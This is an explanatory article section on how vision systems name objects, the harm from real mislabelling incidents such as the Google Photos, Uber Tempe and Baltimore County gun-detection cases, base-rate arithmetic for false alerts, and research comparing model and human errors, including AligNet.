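Sawyer and colleagues also tested the effect of expertise. They told the models to write the word for an expert on the object, claim to be one, and describe the object as that expert. The share of answers with a basic name fell from 60 to 54 per cent for Llama and from 52 to 49 per cent for Molmo. They report test statistics of 77 and 17, but their counts give about 14 and 7. Both drops are still statistically significant at these lower values.

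The cause of the drop is less clear. The models could write at most 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and the expert prompt used up some of them before the description began, so some answers may have been cut off before they reached the object's name. Sawyer and colleagues also didn't check whether the new names were more specific. Even if they were, the shift would differ from the one in people, because bird experts have learned things about robins that other people don't know, while a prompt can only change which of its available names a model uses.

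### Missing distinctions and missing names

A model that labels a robin "bird" may be unable to tell a robin from a jay, or it may tend to use the broader word. The label alone doesn't show which, since the dog experts also said "bird" but named the species when asked.

In the experiment by Ahn and colleagues, one network distinguished categories it could not name. It was trained only on superordinate labels, so it could label both a lion and an orangutan only as "mammal". The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the network's features to identify the 30 basic categories. The classifier was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent using features from the network trained on those categories. Knowing only the superordinate category would have given at most 33 per cent, since each contained three basic ones.

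Lions and orangutans look very different, so this doesn't show that a model trained on "dog" would also separate huskies from malamutes. Finer distinctions may need finer labels, or at least captions that mention breeds. Generative models can also lose a distinction because the part that writes the answer may not use everything in the image features. Ren and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 missed objects that its own image-processing part had detected.

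A fair test of a model that answers "dog" would have three steps: asking it for the breed, asking it to choose between "husky" and "malamute", and training a simple classifier on its image features. If the model cannot name the breed but chooses correctly between the two, it probably makes the distinction but does not usually name it. If it fails both questions but the classifier succeeds, the features contain the difference but the model does not connect it with the right words. If the classifier fails too, the distinction is probably missing, and asking for a more specific name will only produce a guess. The 2026 benchmark by Yu and colleagues tests both the answers and the image features of vision-language models, so it suits this question better than a count of the names they give unprompted.

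## What has happened when deployed systems mislabelled people and objects?

When a deployed vision system mislabels something, the harm depends on the label and on what people or machines do in response. The best-documented cases range from an insulting label in a photo album to a fatal car crash, and in several, a person was responsible for checking the system's output.

### Names for people

On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had put pictures of him and a friend in an album called "Gorillas". The month-old service labelled photographs automatically, and nobody at Google checked the labels before users saw them. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter, and Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer, replied within hours. The company said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and soon removed the label altogether.

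In 2018, the magazine *Wired* uploaded more than 40,000 pictures of animals to Google Photos to check whether the "gorilla" label had come back. The service could find pandas and poodles, but searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. In 2023, the *New York Times* still got no results for gorillas from either Google's software or Apple's. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm.

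Two former Google employees told the *Times* that the training data had contained too few photographs of Black people. Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from memory rather than a published investigation.

Removing the label stopped the service from tagging people as gorillas, but it now misses every real gorilla. That trade makes sense because calling a person a gorilla repeats an old racist insult, while being unable to search for zoo pictures does very little harm. Zunger wrote at the time that the system had once tagged people of all races as dogs, which caused no comparable outrage. Yet in the category trees that researchers use to grade mistakes, a gorilla is much closer to a person than a dog is, so "gorilla" would count as the milder error.

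In September 2021, the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had automatically asked viewers of a video of Black men whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had posted the video in June 2020. It showed the men in disputes with white civilians and police officers. A former Facebook employee had made a screenshot of the prompt public. Facebook apologised for "an unacceptable error" and switched off the feature while it looked for the cause, which it did not give at the time. The label was literally true, because all people are primates, but nobody would normally describe a video of people that way. A grading scheme that checks only whether a label is true would miss this error.

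### A pedestrian without a stable label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. The software then switched its classification of her several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never classified her as a pedestrian.

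The software used the object's label to predict its movement, whereas a human driver would not have needed to identify the object before braking. The software could predict that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along its lane, but it treated an "other" object as stationary. Each time the label changed, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it did not detect that something was steadily crossing the road. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

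The software calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened. It still did not brake immediately, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to stop false alarms from making the car brake violently. A car at that speed covers about 20 metres a second and needs roughly 30 metres to stop on a dry road. Uber's car was more than 100 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her, but less than 25 metres away when the software predicted the collision.

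The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber suspended its road tests and settled with Herzberg's family. It later changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and removed the one-second delay. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

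### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

Some American schools now use software that searches their security camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, bought such a system from the Virginia company Omnilert in 2023. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that the software scores how likely it is that an object is a weapon. If the score passes a set threshold, Omnilert's staff review the image before it goes to the schools. The district's safety staff then either validate the alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it, which means nobody acts on it.

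On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a lift home after football practice. He had a packet of Doritos. The software reported a possible gun, and Omnilert's staff passed the alert on. The times below come from school officials, as The Baltimore Banner reported them, except for the dispatch time, which comes from a lawsuit the four students later filed.

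| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Safety officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The school's principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 pm | The police dispatch officers |
| 7.23 pm | Officers arrive at the school |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes the students' complaint about the police response. According to the complaint, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with their guns drawn. The officers made all four boys kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. One officer allegedly said as he left, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

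Omnilert first said that the system had "operated as designed", because it had detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review* reports that the district's superintendent took the same view. But after the students sued, Omnilert told the local television station WMAR-2 News that what they went through "should not have happened" (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*).

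The students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. They allege unreasonable search, false imprisonment and negligence, and claim that the schools had "no standards or protocols" against false alerts (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun*). Their lawyer also mentions products liability (WSVN, *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*). The case could therefore test whether the seller of a detector is liable for its false alarms (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

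### The packet or the hand?

The students attribute the alert to the crisp packet. An Omnilert spokesperson had similarly said that the light on the packet and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that the packet looked like a gun.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and came to a different conclusion in November 2025. According to the passages of its report that The Baltimore Banner quotes, the system reacted to a "perceived threat" from the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet alone. He was holding an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the inspector mentioned the object's reflective properties.

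These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the item was the packet, the software responded to a shiny object held at a certain angle, so both the hand and the packet contributed. The descriptions do not show which cue was decisive. To find out, an investigator would have to run the software on the same pose with an empty hand, and on the packet lying on a bench.

The inspector also examined complaints that the software targets students of colour, and found no bias on the grounds that it does not consider race or gender and only follows moving objects. That rules out decisions based directly on race, but the software could still make more errors about one group, for instance if dark objects are harder to make out against dark skin. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather also suspects human bias, and doubts that the principal would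 have contacted the police about white students.

### What the 99 per cent figure means

The students say that more than 99 per cent of the alerts in Baltimore County were false positives, citing the inspector. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents 99 per cent as the inspector's own finding.

According to Matthews, fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required staff to notify the police. Some of the others showed replica weapons, or objects that deserved a closer look. A replica that most people would also call a gun is a false alarm for the police, but hardly a failure of machine vision. The share of alerts that misidentified an object must therefore be lower than the share that did not require notifying the police, but nobody has published how much lower.

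The inspector found that Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software flagged. So of every 2,500 flagged objects, about 100 reached the district and fewer than one required the police.

According to the complaint, the software gave the Kenwood image a 90 per cent probability of showing a gun. If such scores were reliable, nine in ten images with that score would show one. The inspector's figures do not test this directly, because they cover alerts with all scores. But a score that is accurate in the laboratory can be badly wrong in a school, where guns appear in far fewer pictures. Suppose that a developer tests a detector on equal numbers of pictures with and without guns, and that 90 per cent of the pictures scored at 90 per cent do show guns. Gun pictures are then nine times as likely as harmless ones to get that score. At that ratio, in a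 school where only one picture in a million shows a gun, a picture with that score has about a nine in a million chance of showing one.

### Why nearly all alerts are false

Guns are so rare in schools that even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts. The district has said that it connected more than 7,000 cameras to the system, while the inspector counted 9,500. Take the lower number and assume that each camera gives one false alert per 1,000 days. Over a school year of 180 days, the total is

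$$7{,}000 \times 180 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 1{,}260$$

If one visible gun appears during the year and the system detects it, 1,260 of the year's 1,261 alerts, or 99.92 per cent, are false. Yet on any one day, a camera with no gun in view has a 99.9 per cent chance of raising no alert. Both percentages are accurate, though a company could advertise only the second and a critic could quote only the first.

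Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before any alert, the odds that a given camera will show a gun on a given day are about 1 to 1,260,000. An alert is certain if there is a gun and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if there is none, so it multiplies the odds by 1,000:

$$\frac{P(\text{gun}\mid\text{alert})}{P(\text{no gun}\mid\text{alert})} = 1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}260{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}260}$$

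An alert therefore makes the presence of a gun much more likely, but guns are so rare that it is still very unlikely. The next table shows how much less often the software would have to raise false alarms, assuming it still detected the one gun every time.

| False alerts per camera | False alerts in 180 days | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 days | 1,260 | 99.9% |
| One in 10,000 days | 126 | 99.2% |
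| One in 100,000 days | 12.6 | 92.6% |
| One in 1,000,000 days | 1.26 | 55.8% |

Even with a thousandfold improvement, most alerts would be false. The assumed rates are illustrative but not extreme. They amount to 7 false alerts a day across the district, while the students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the real number was 12. His claim is consistent with the thousands of alerts that The Baltimore Banner says district staff received in about two years.

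Even a well-made detector can therefore produce a high share of false alerts. When it does, whoever receives an alert should expect it to be false until someone has looked at the picture.

### Thresholds and the cost of each error

Raising the score needed for an alert would reduce false alerts, but the software would also miss more real guns, because guns that are far away, badly lit or half hidden by a hand can get low scores.

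The right threshold depends on how much each error costs. Suppose again that one visible gun appears in a school year. At a low threshold, the software has a 95 per cent chance of detecting it and produces 1,260 false alerts. At a high threshold, it has a 60 per cent chance and produces 126. If $M$ is the cost of missing a gun and $F$ the cost of a false alert, the expected costs are

$$\text{low: } 0.05M + 1{,}260F \qquad\qquad \text{high: } 0.40M + 126F$$

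The low threshold is better if $0.35M$ is more than $1{,}134F$, that is, if missing a gun is more than 3,240 times as bad as a false alert. It plainly is if a false alert takes a few seconds of a reviewer's attention. Omnilert reasons this way when it says its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome".

But if every false alert brought armed officers, the low threshold would mean 3,240 extra armed responses for each extra gun detected. In any of them, a frightened teenager might run or an officer might shoot. The Kenwood students' lawyer says they still have flashbacks, nightmares and anxiety, and Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that Allen was in therapy. A threshold low enough to be sensible when people review the alerts would be reckless if alerts sent police directly, so the system depends on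 keeping review separate from the decision to send police.

Uber faced a similar choice, and its one-second delay reduced the harm from false alarms but slowed the response to real emergencies. Google in effect set the threshold for "gorilla" so high that no photo, including one of a real gorilla, could get the label.

That comparison also assumes that detecting a gun prevents harm. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, there is little or no empirical evidence that these systems have prevented a shooting in a real setting such as a school. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who studies them, told the magazine that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that their real-world success is still unknown. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but this number includes fake ones and doesn't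 show how many real guns the software missed.

### The gun that Omnilert did not detect

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school was using Omnilert's gun-detection software, which sent no alert about his gun.

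A spokesman for the school district blamed the position of the cameras. He added that the system did detect the guns of the police officers who came to the school, as Gizmodo reported that week. Omnilert told Undark that nobody had brandished the weapon within view of a camera running gun detection. The company has since advised schools to turn the software on for all suitable cameras, which suggests that some cameras at Antioch were not running it.

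If these accounts are right, the software never received a picture of the gun, so it did not misread one and no threshold would have helped. The software can't detect a pistol in a bag or a pocket, and people often hide guns until they use them. Once the shooting started, even a prompt alert would probably have come too late, since the reviewers in Baltimore County took one to two minutes to check their alert.

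In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to Matthews, the student alleges that the software failed to identify the handgun before the shooting, and that Omnilert did not properly disclose how much detection depends on lighting, distance, camera placement and whether the weapon is visible. No court has found these allegations to be true. Schools need to know such limits before they buy the system, because parents who hear that a school uses gun-detection software may assume it can find a gun that a student has hidden.

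### Where human review failed

At Kenwood, the officials responsible for the final check recognised a packet of crisps and cancelled the alert within two minutes, according to the complaint as summarised in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four*. Omnilert's reviewers had approved the same alert within seconds. The extra time may have helped the officials, but they may also have had better pictures or different training.

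The alert was then cancelled, but not everyone who had received it noticed right away. The inspector found that the notification had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department, so they already had the alert on their phones while others were still deciding whether it was real. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture, which the inspector warned could make a phone user overlook the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to the police.

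The students' lawyer, however, says that the principal overrode the cancellation. The inspector's account supports the district's version, in which she did not know about it. In either case, she was able to bypass the district's procedure, which required her to deal with the central safety office. The superintendent had described a process in which police respond only after someone verifies a threat, but in practice a phone call to the officer assigned to the school was enough to bring them.

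The police could still have caught the mistake. The students allege that the responding officers had the picture of Allen with the crisps but did not look at it properly before drawing their guns. Their lawyer also asks why none of the ten police recipients told those officers that the alert was false. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking*, the inspector noted a more general weakness, which is that the district loses control of the notifications once the police are involved.

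Omnilert now stresses that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That puts the responsibility on the people who received the alert, but the company's own messages made the cancellation easy to miss. A safer design would send the picture only to the reviewers until they had decided, or print "cancelled" across a cancelled picture so that anyone who enlarged it would see the word.

Reviewers can also agree with the software when it is wrong. In December 2025, a ZeroEyes system flagged a student at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, and the company's reviewers passed the alert on. The school went into lockdown. Police found a student in a military-style costume who had been carrying a clarinet. The company told the *Washington Post* that it did not consider this an error, because the student had held the clarinet like a rifle and it was better to send the police than not to. The principal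 also said the student had held it like a weapon, so the picture may have been ambiguous. But the reviewers treated an ambiguous picture as enough reason to send armed officers into a school. Undark reports that the process is said to take less than five seconds from capturing the image to dispatching the police in such systems, which leaves a reviewer almost no time to watch more of the video or telephone the school.

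The rarity of real guns also makes the reviewers' task harder. Someone in Baltimore County who cancelled every alert without looking would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time, but would have missed every real gun. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB similarly warned that people who monitor a machine that seldom needs them tend to stop paying attention. Uber had done too little to prevent this. A school system could measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally inserting test pictures of guns, as long as those pictures could never reach the police.

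The inspector recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the alert in the same format, and hold joint training with the police twice a year. The district had told investigators that administrators received training in person before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance records. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police in November 2025.

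Parkville High School, in the same district, had another false alarm that month. Staff moved students while police searched the building and found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The Kenwood students want a court to stop the district from using Omnilert until it has better procedures and training. The district told TMZ that it still uses the system in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

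## Are models getting closer to human perception?

The officials who reviewed the Kenwood alert saw a packet of crisps where the software had reported a gun. Accuracy scores can't show whether such disagreements are becoming rarer, because they depend only on the number of errors, not on which images caused them. Suppose a person and a network each name 80 of the same 100 photographs correctly. If the person fails on 20 blurred pictures and the network on 20 sharp pictures of animals in odd places, they are equally accurate but share no errors.

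Models make fewer errors than they used to. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares picture descriptions by vision-language models from the past decade. Every model recognised objects well in MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. On another collection, the older models made more recognition errors, but the number fell over time. Newer models still make mistakes. For example, a Gemini model described a lamp as a second gun. The fall in errors also doesn't show whether the remaining ones resemble those that people make.

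### Counting shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It shows how far two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Two observers agree on an image, in this sense, if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the share of images on which they will agree by chance is

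$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare questionnaire answers, sets the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ against this figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If two observers each classify 80 per cent of 1,000 images correctly, by chance they will both be right on about 64 per cent and both wrong on about 4 per cent, so their expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is 0.68. If they actually agree on 75 per cent, kappa is 0.07 / 0.32, or about 0.22. Each observer then makes 200 errors, and 75 of these are on the same images, compared with 40 expected by chance. Kappa would be 1 if all 200 were on the same images, and negative if fewer than 40 were.

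Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa can be read as a rate of copying when two observers are equally accurate. A kappa of 0.22 is what we would get if one observer copied whether the other was right or wrong on 22 per cent of the images and otherwise answered independently.

Kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. Suppose a person is right about 72 per cent of images and a model about 95 per cent. Even if the person missed every image that the model missed, the two would agree on only 77 per cent. Chance agreement is about 70 per cent, so kappa could not exceed 0.24. A model can therefore look less human because it is better at the task. Kappa also doesn't take into account which wrong answer each observer gave. If a person calls a bear a dog and a model calls it a keyboard, they count as agreeing.

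### From 2020 to 2026

The networks of 2020 shared few errors with people beyond those expected by chance. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks with ten people who had seen each image for a fifth of a second. They measured the overlap in errors beyond chance with a statistic called kappa. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50, slightly below the 0.080 for AlexNet, a network from 2012.

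CORnet-S did no better, although it was modelled on the primate visual system. Its kappa with people was 0.066. It also led Brain-Score, a ranking of how well networks match brain activity and behaviour. Its kappa with the ResNet-50 was 0.711, so its errors were much more like an ordinary network's than a person's. The networks were generally more consistent with one another than people were.

In 2021, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* extended the comparison to 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of distorted or restyled images. The best models were now more accurate than people on most of the sets. The comparison favoured the models, because people again saw each image for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. The models still made mistakes on different images from people, though this difference was smaller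 on some sets for models trained on more images.

Klein and colleagues later added confidence intervals to these results. People were still more consistent with one another than with the models, but every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, any of the top ten models could have been the second most consistent with people. With 400 images, an interval can be 0.2 wide, about the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, difficult enough that accuracy is around 75 per cent.

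*LAION-C* (2025) introduced new distortions for models trained on huge collections of web images. Agreement between people and models, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. The models chose one of 16 categories for each of 80 black silhouettes, which ten people had labelled for an earlier study. The table shows some of the results. The human kappa is the average for pairs of people, while each model's kappa compares it with all ten people.

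| Observer | Accuracy (%) | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9 | 0.489 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 70.0 | 0.452 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 75.0 | 0.453 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 83.8 | 0.365 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8 | 0.372 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 82.1 | 0.478 |
| GPT-5 | 78.5 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1 | 0.493 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7 | 0.389 |
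| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5 | 0.319 |

Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of them also matched the human kappa: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The median kappa of the other 30 was 78 per cent of the human value. Newer versions were not always more human-like, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.6.

The models also differed in how often they gave the most common human answer, right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was correct on 82.5 per cent of the silhouettes but gave the most common human answer on only 71.3 per cent. GPT-5.4 was correct on 77.5 per cent and gave the most common human answer on 80.0 per cent, so it must sometimes have given that answer when it was wrong.

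These results are the best evidence so far that a model can be as consistent with people as people are with one another. However, eighty images leave wide margins of error, and kappa between individual people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Geirhos and colleagues had also already found the gap narrowing on silhouettes in 2020, so the result may not hold for harder cases, such as images with conflicting shape and texture.

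Human-like errors on silhouettes did not predict human-like judgements elsewhere, either. Athreya and Malladi also asked models to pick the odd one out of three objects. Claude Opus 4.6 made the most common human choice 40.4 per cent of the time, barely more than the 39 per cent it would get by always naming the same position. GPT-5.5 did best, at 56.2 per cent. When people answered the same questions again, their most common choice stayed the same 86.3 per cent of the time.

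### Does scale close the gap?

"Scale" can mean more training data or a larger network, and the evidence for the two differs. In the 2021 study, training on more images improved accuracy on distorted pictures more than any advance in network design. The largest training sets had 940 million images, compared with about a million in ImageNet. In many cases, the models trained on more images also made errors more like people's.

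A larger network trained on the same images may not become more human-like. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, compared small, medium and large versions of a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet. On an odd-one-out test, the small version matched people's choices 39.3 per cent of the time, the medium one 34.9 and the large one 34.8. Guessing would match 33.3 per cent of the time. Training a network to separate a fixed list of categories doesn't require it to represent a dog as more similar to a fish than to a chair, whatever the network's size.

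Among the 16 networks of 2020, those with higher ImageNet accuracy made less human-like errors on ordinary photographs, as measured by kappa. This finding is weak because it relied on only two people, and everyone was around 96 per cent correct, which left few errors to compare. On line drawings and images with conflicting cues, accuracy made no difference to kappa, and on silhouettes the more accurate networks made more human-like errors.

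In the 2026 results, accuracy and kappa had a weak positive rank correlation of 0.38 across the 45 models. Differences in accuracy limit kappa somewhat, as Klein and colleagues showed, but they can't explain most of the gap here. A model that is 84 per cent accurate could still reach a kappa of about 0.66 with a person who is 72 per cent accurate, far above the 0.372 of Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro, the most accurate model, still matched the human level of kappa. High accuracy is therefore compatible with human-like errors but doesn't guarantee them.

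Results on two collections of difficult photographs also show how much a model's accuracy depends on its training. ObjectNet contains household objects in unusual positions and places. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that models tend to mislabel but people find easier. Using figures from an earlier survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues give the following accuracies, in per cent, for a medium-sized vision transformer after four kinds of training.

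| Training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 75.7 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Adversarial training | 73.4 | 19.2 | 8.8 |
| Filling in hidden parts of images, then labels | 83.6 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| Matching images to text (CLIP) | 68.4 | 45.0 | 50.0 |

CLIP was the least accurate of the four on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the most accurate on both difficult collections. It trained on far more varied images than the others, so its results in the table could reflect the effect of text, the effect of data, or both. Adversarial training did not help with either difficult collection. All these scores are for one modest design, so they are a baseline rather than the best that larger models can do in 2026.

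### How AligNet works

Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to make models more human-like directly with AligNet, a method published in *Nature* in November 2025. It starts from a task of picking the odd one out of three pictures. For a network, the similarity of two pictures is found by multiplying the matching numbers in their embeddings and adding up the results. The odd one out is the picture left over after the two most similar are paired.

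Psychologists had collected millions of human odd-one-out choices in a dataset called THINGS, but Lampinen and Greff explain that these choices cover only a few thousand images. A large model trained directly on so few images would memorise them and lose many of its earlier skills. AligNet uses three steps to avoid this.

**Build a teacher.** The researchers took SigLIP-So400m, a network trained to match images with text, and left it unchanged. They added a simple adjustment to its output,

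$$x' = Wx + b$$

where $x$ is a picture's embedding, and training sets the values in $W$ and $b$. A penalty kept the adjustment close to uniform scaling, so that pictures the network already placed close together would stay close. The teacher learned how divided people's choices were likely to be, not just which choice won. Its agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, near the estimated limit of 66.7.

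**Generate judgements.** The teacher sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters of related pictures. The researchers then drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the softmax function turned the three similarities into probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives fox and cat a similarity of 2, fox and starfish 1, and cat and starfish 0. The probability that fox and cat belong together, leaving the starfish out, is

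$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{0}} \approx 0.67$$

The cat is the odd one out with a probability of 0.24 and the fox with 0.09.

**Fine-tune other models.** Each "student" model learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For one set of pictures, the training penalty is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p \ln\frac{p}{q} + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability for a pair and $q$ the student's. If the student gives the starfish 0.25, the cat 0.60 and the fox 0.15, the sum is about 0.39, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The last term penalises changes to the student's settings $\theta$ from their original values $\theta_0$, which helps it keep what it had learned before.

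### Agreement with people at different levels

The researchers collected a new dataset of human choices, called Levels, to test the student models. It includes answers from 473 people, and five people judged each set of three ImageNet photographs. The photographs come from three categories in coarse sets, one category in fine sets, and two categories in class-boundary sets.

The table gives the percentage of sets on which a model made the same choice as most people. The ranges cover seven students. For comparison, the researchers also trained students on a version of the teacher without the human adjustment.

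| Observer | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, compared with the others | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |
| Students before training | 35.5–57.4 | 40.8–62.9 | 70.4–93.7 |
| Students of the unadjusted teacher | 49.4–58.8 | 55.3–59.8 | 88.5–93.2 |
| Students after AligNet | 65.7–68.6 | 58.9–62.9 | 93.1–94.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |

The models improved most on coarse judgements. Before training, they matched people about 36 to 57 per cent of the time. The large vision transformer went from the lowest score to the highest, so it evidently had the capacity for human-like judgements, but nothing had required it to learn them. Student models trained from the unadjusted teacher never exceeded 58.8 per cent, which is good evidence that the human choices caused the improvement.

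That evidence is weaker for fine-grained and class-boundary judgements, because copying the unadjusted teacher already produced much of the gain there. DINOv1, a network trained without labels, had the best fine-grained score before AligNet training, which left that score unchanged at 62.9 per cent. The THINGS dataset consists mostly of comparisons between different kinds of object, so it gave the teacher few examples of how people compare two dogs or two chairs.

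The aligned models' coarse and class-boundary scores are higher than the human ones because the models only have to match the majority. If four of five people choose the starfish in every set, and the five take turns dissenting, each person agrees with the majority 80 per cent of the time. A model that has learned the typical choice without any one person's quirks always chooses the starfish, so it agrees 100 per cent of the time, although it sees nothing that people miss.

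Muttenthaler and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as especially weak on coarse judgements because AligNet's students did better. But it agreed with the human majority almost exactly as often as an individual person did, except on fine judgements, where it was about 5 points behind. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller model, scored 55.0 per cent on coarse judgements. Vision-language models may therefore be approaching human agreement without special training, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

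The aligned models' uncertainty across choices also became more like people's. People take longer over difficult sets. Before training, the uncertainty of the models' coarse judgements had almost no correlation with people's response times. Afterwards, the correlation was between 0.4 and 0.5.

### Did alignment make the models more robust?

Human-like judgements also made the models more useful for other tasks. The researchers gave them one labelled example of each category, such as one photograph of each kind of flower, and tested them on new pictures. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. All the models also improved on a test in which they learned categories such as "dog" from some breeds and had to recognise dogs of other breeds.

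One reason may be that alignment regroups pictures by what they show. Before alignment, the medium-sized vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed lizards with other animals. A model that has learned "animal" from a picture of a lizard is then less likely to apply the label to a leaf.

Alignment raised every model's accuracy on ImageNet-A, by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. The medium-sized vision transformer still reached only 15.2 per cent after alignment, while an aligned SigLIP of the same size reached 37.0, so the original training mattered more than alignment. The gains were smaller on sketches, sculptures and damaged photographs, where the SigLIP models became slightly worse.

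Some of these gains may come from copying a strong teacher network rather than from the human judgements. But the teacher also improved on the test with unfamiliar breeds when the researchers trained it on AligNet's judgements. That improvement could not have come from copying a better network, so the human judgements probably contributed.

### Same judgements, different mechanisms

A model can make the same judgements as people without reaching them in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that follow different procedures but always return the same list. They therefore treat similar errors as necessary for a similar strategy, but not as proof of one. Even this requirement is hard to apply, because people who presumably see in much the same way often have a low kappa with one another.

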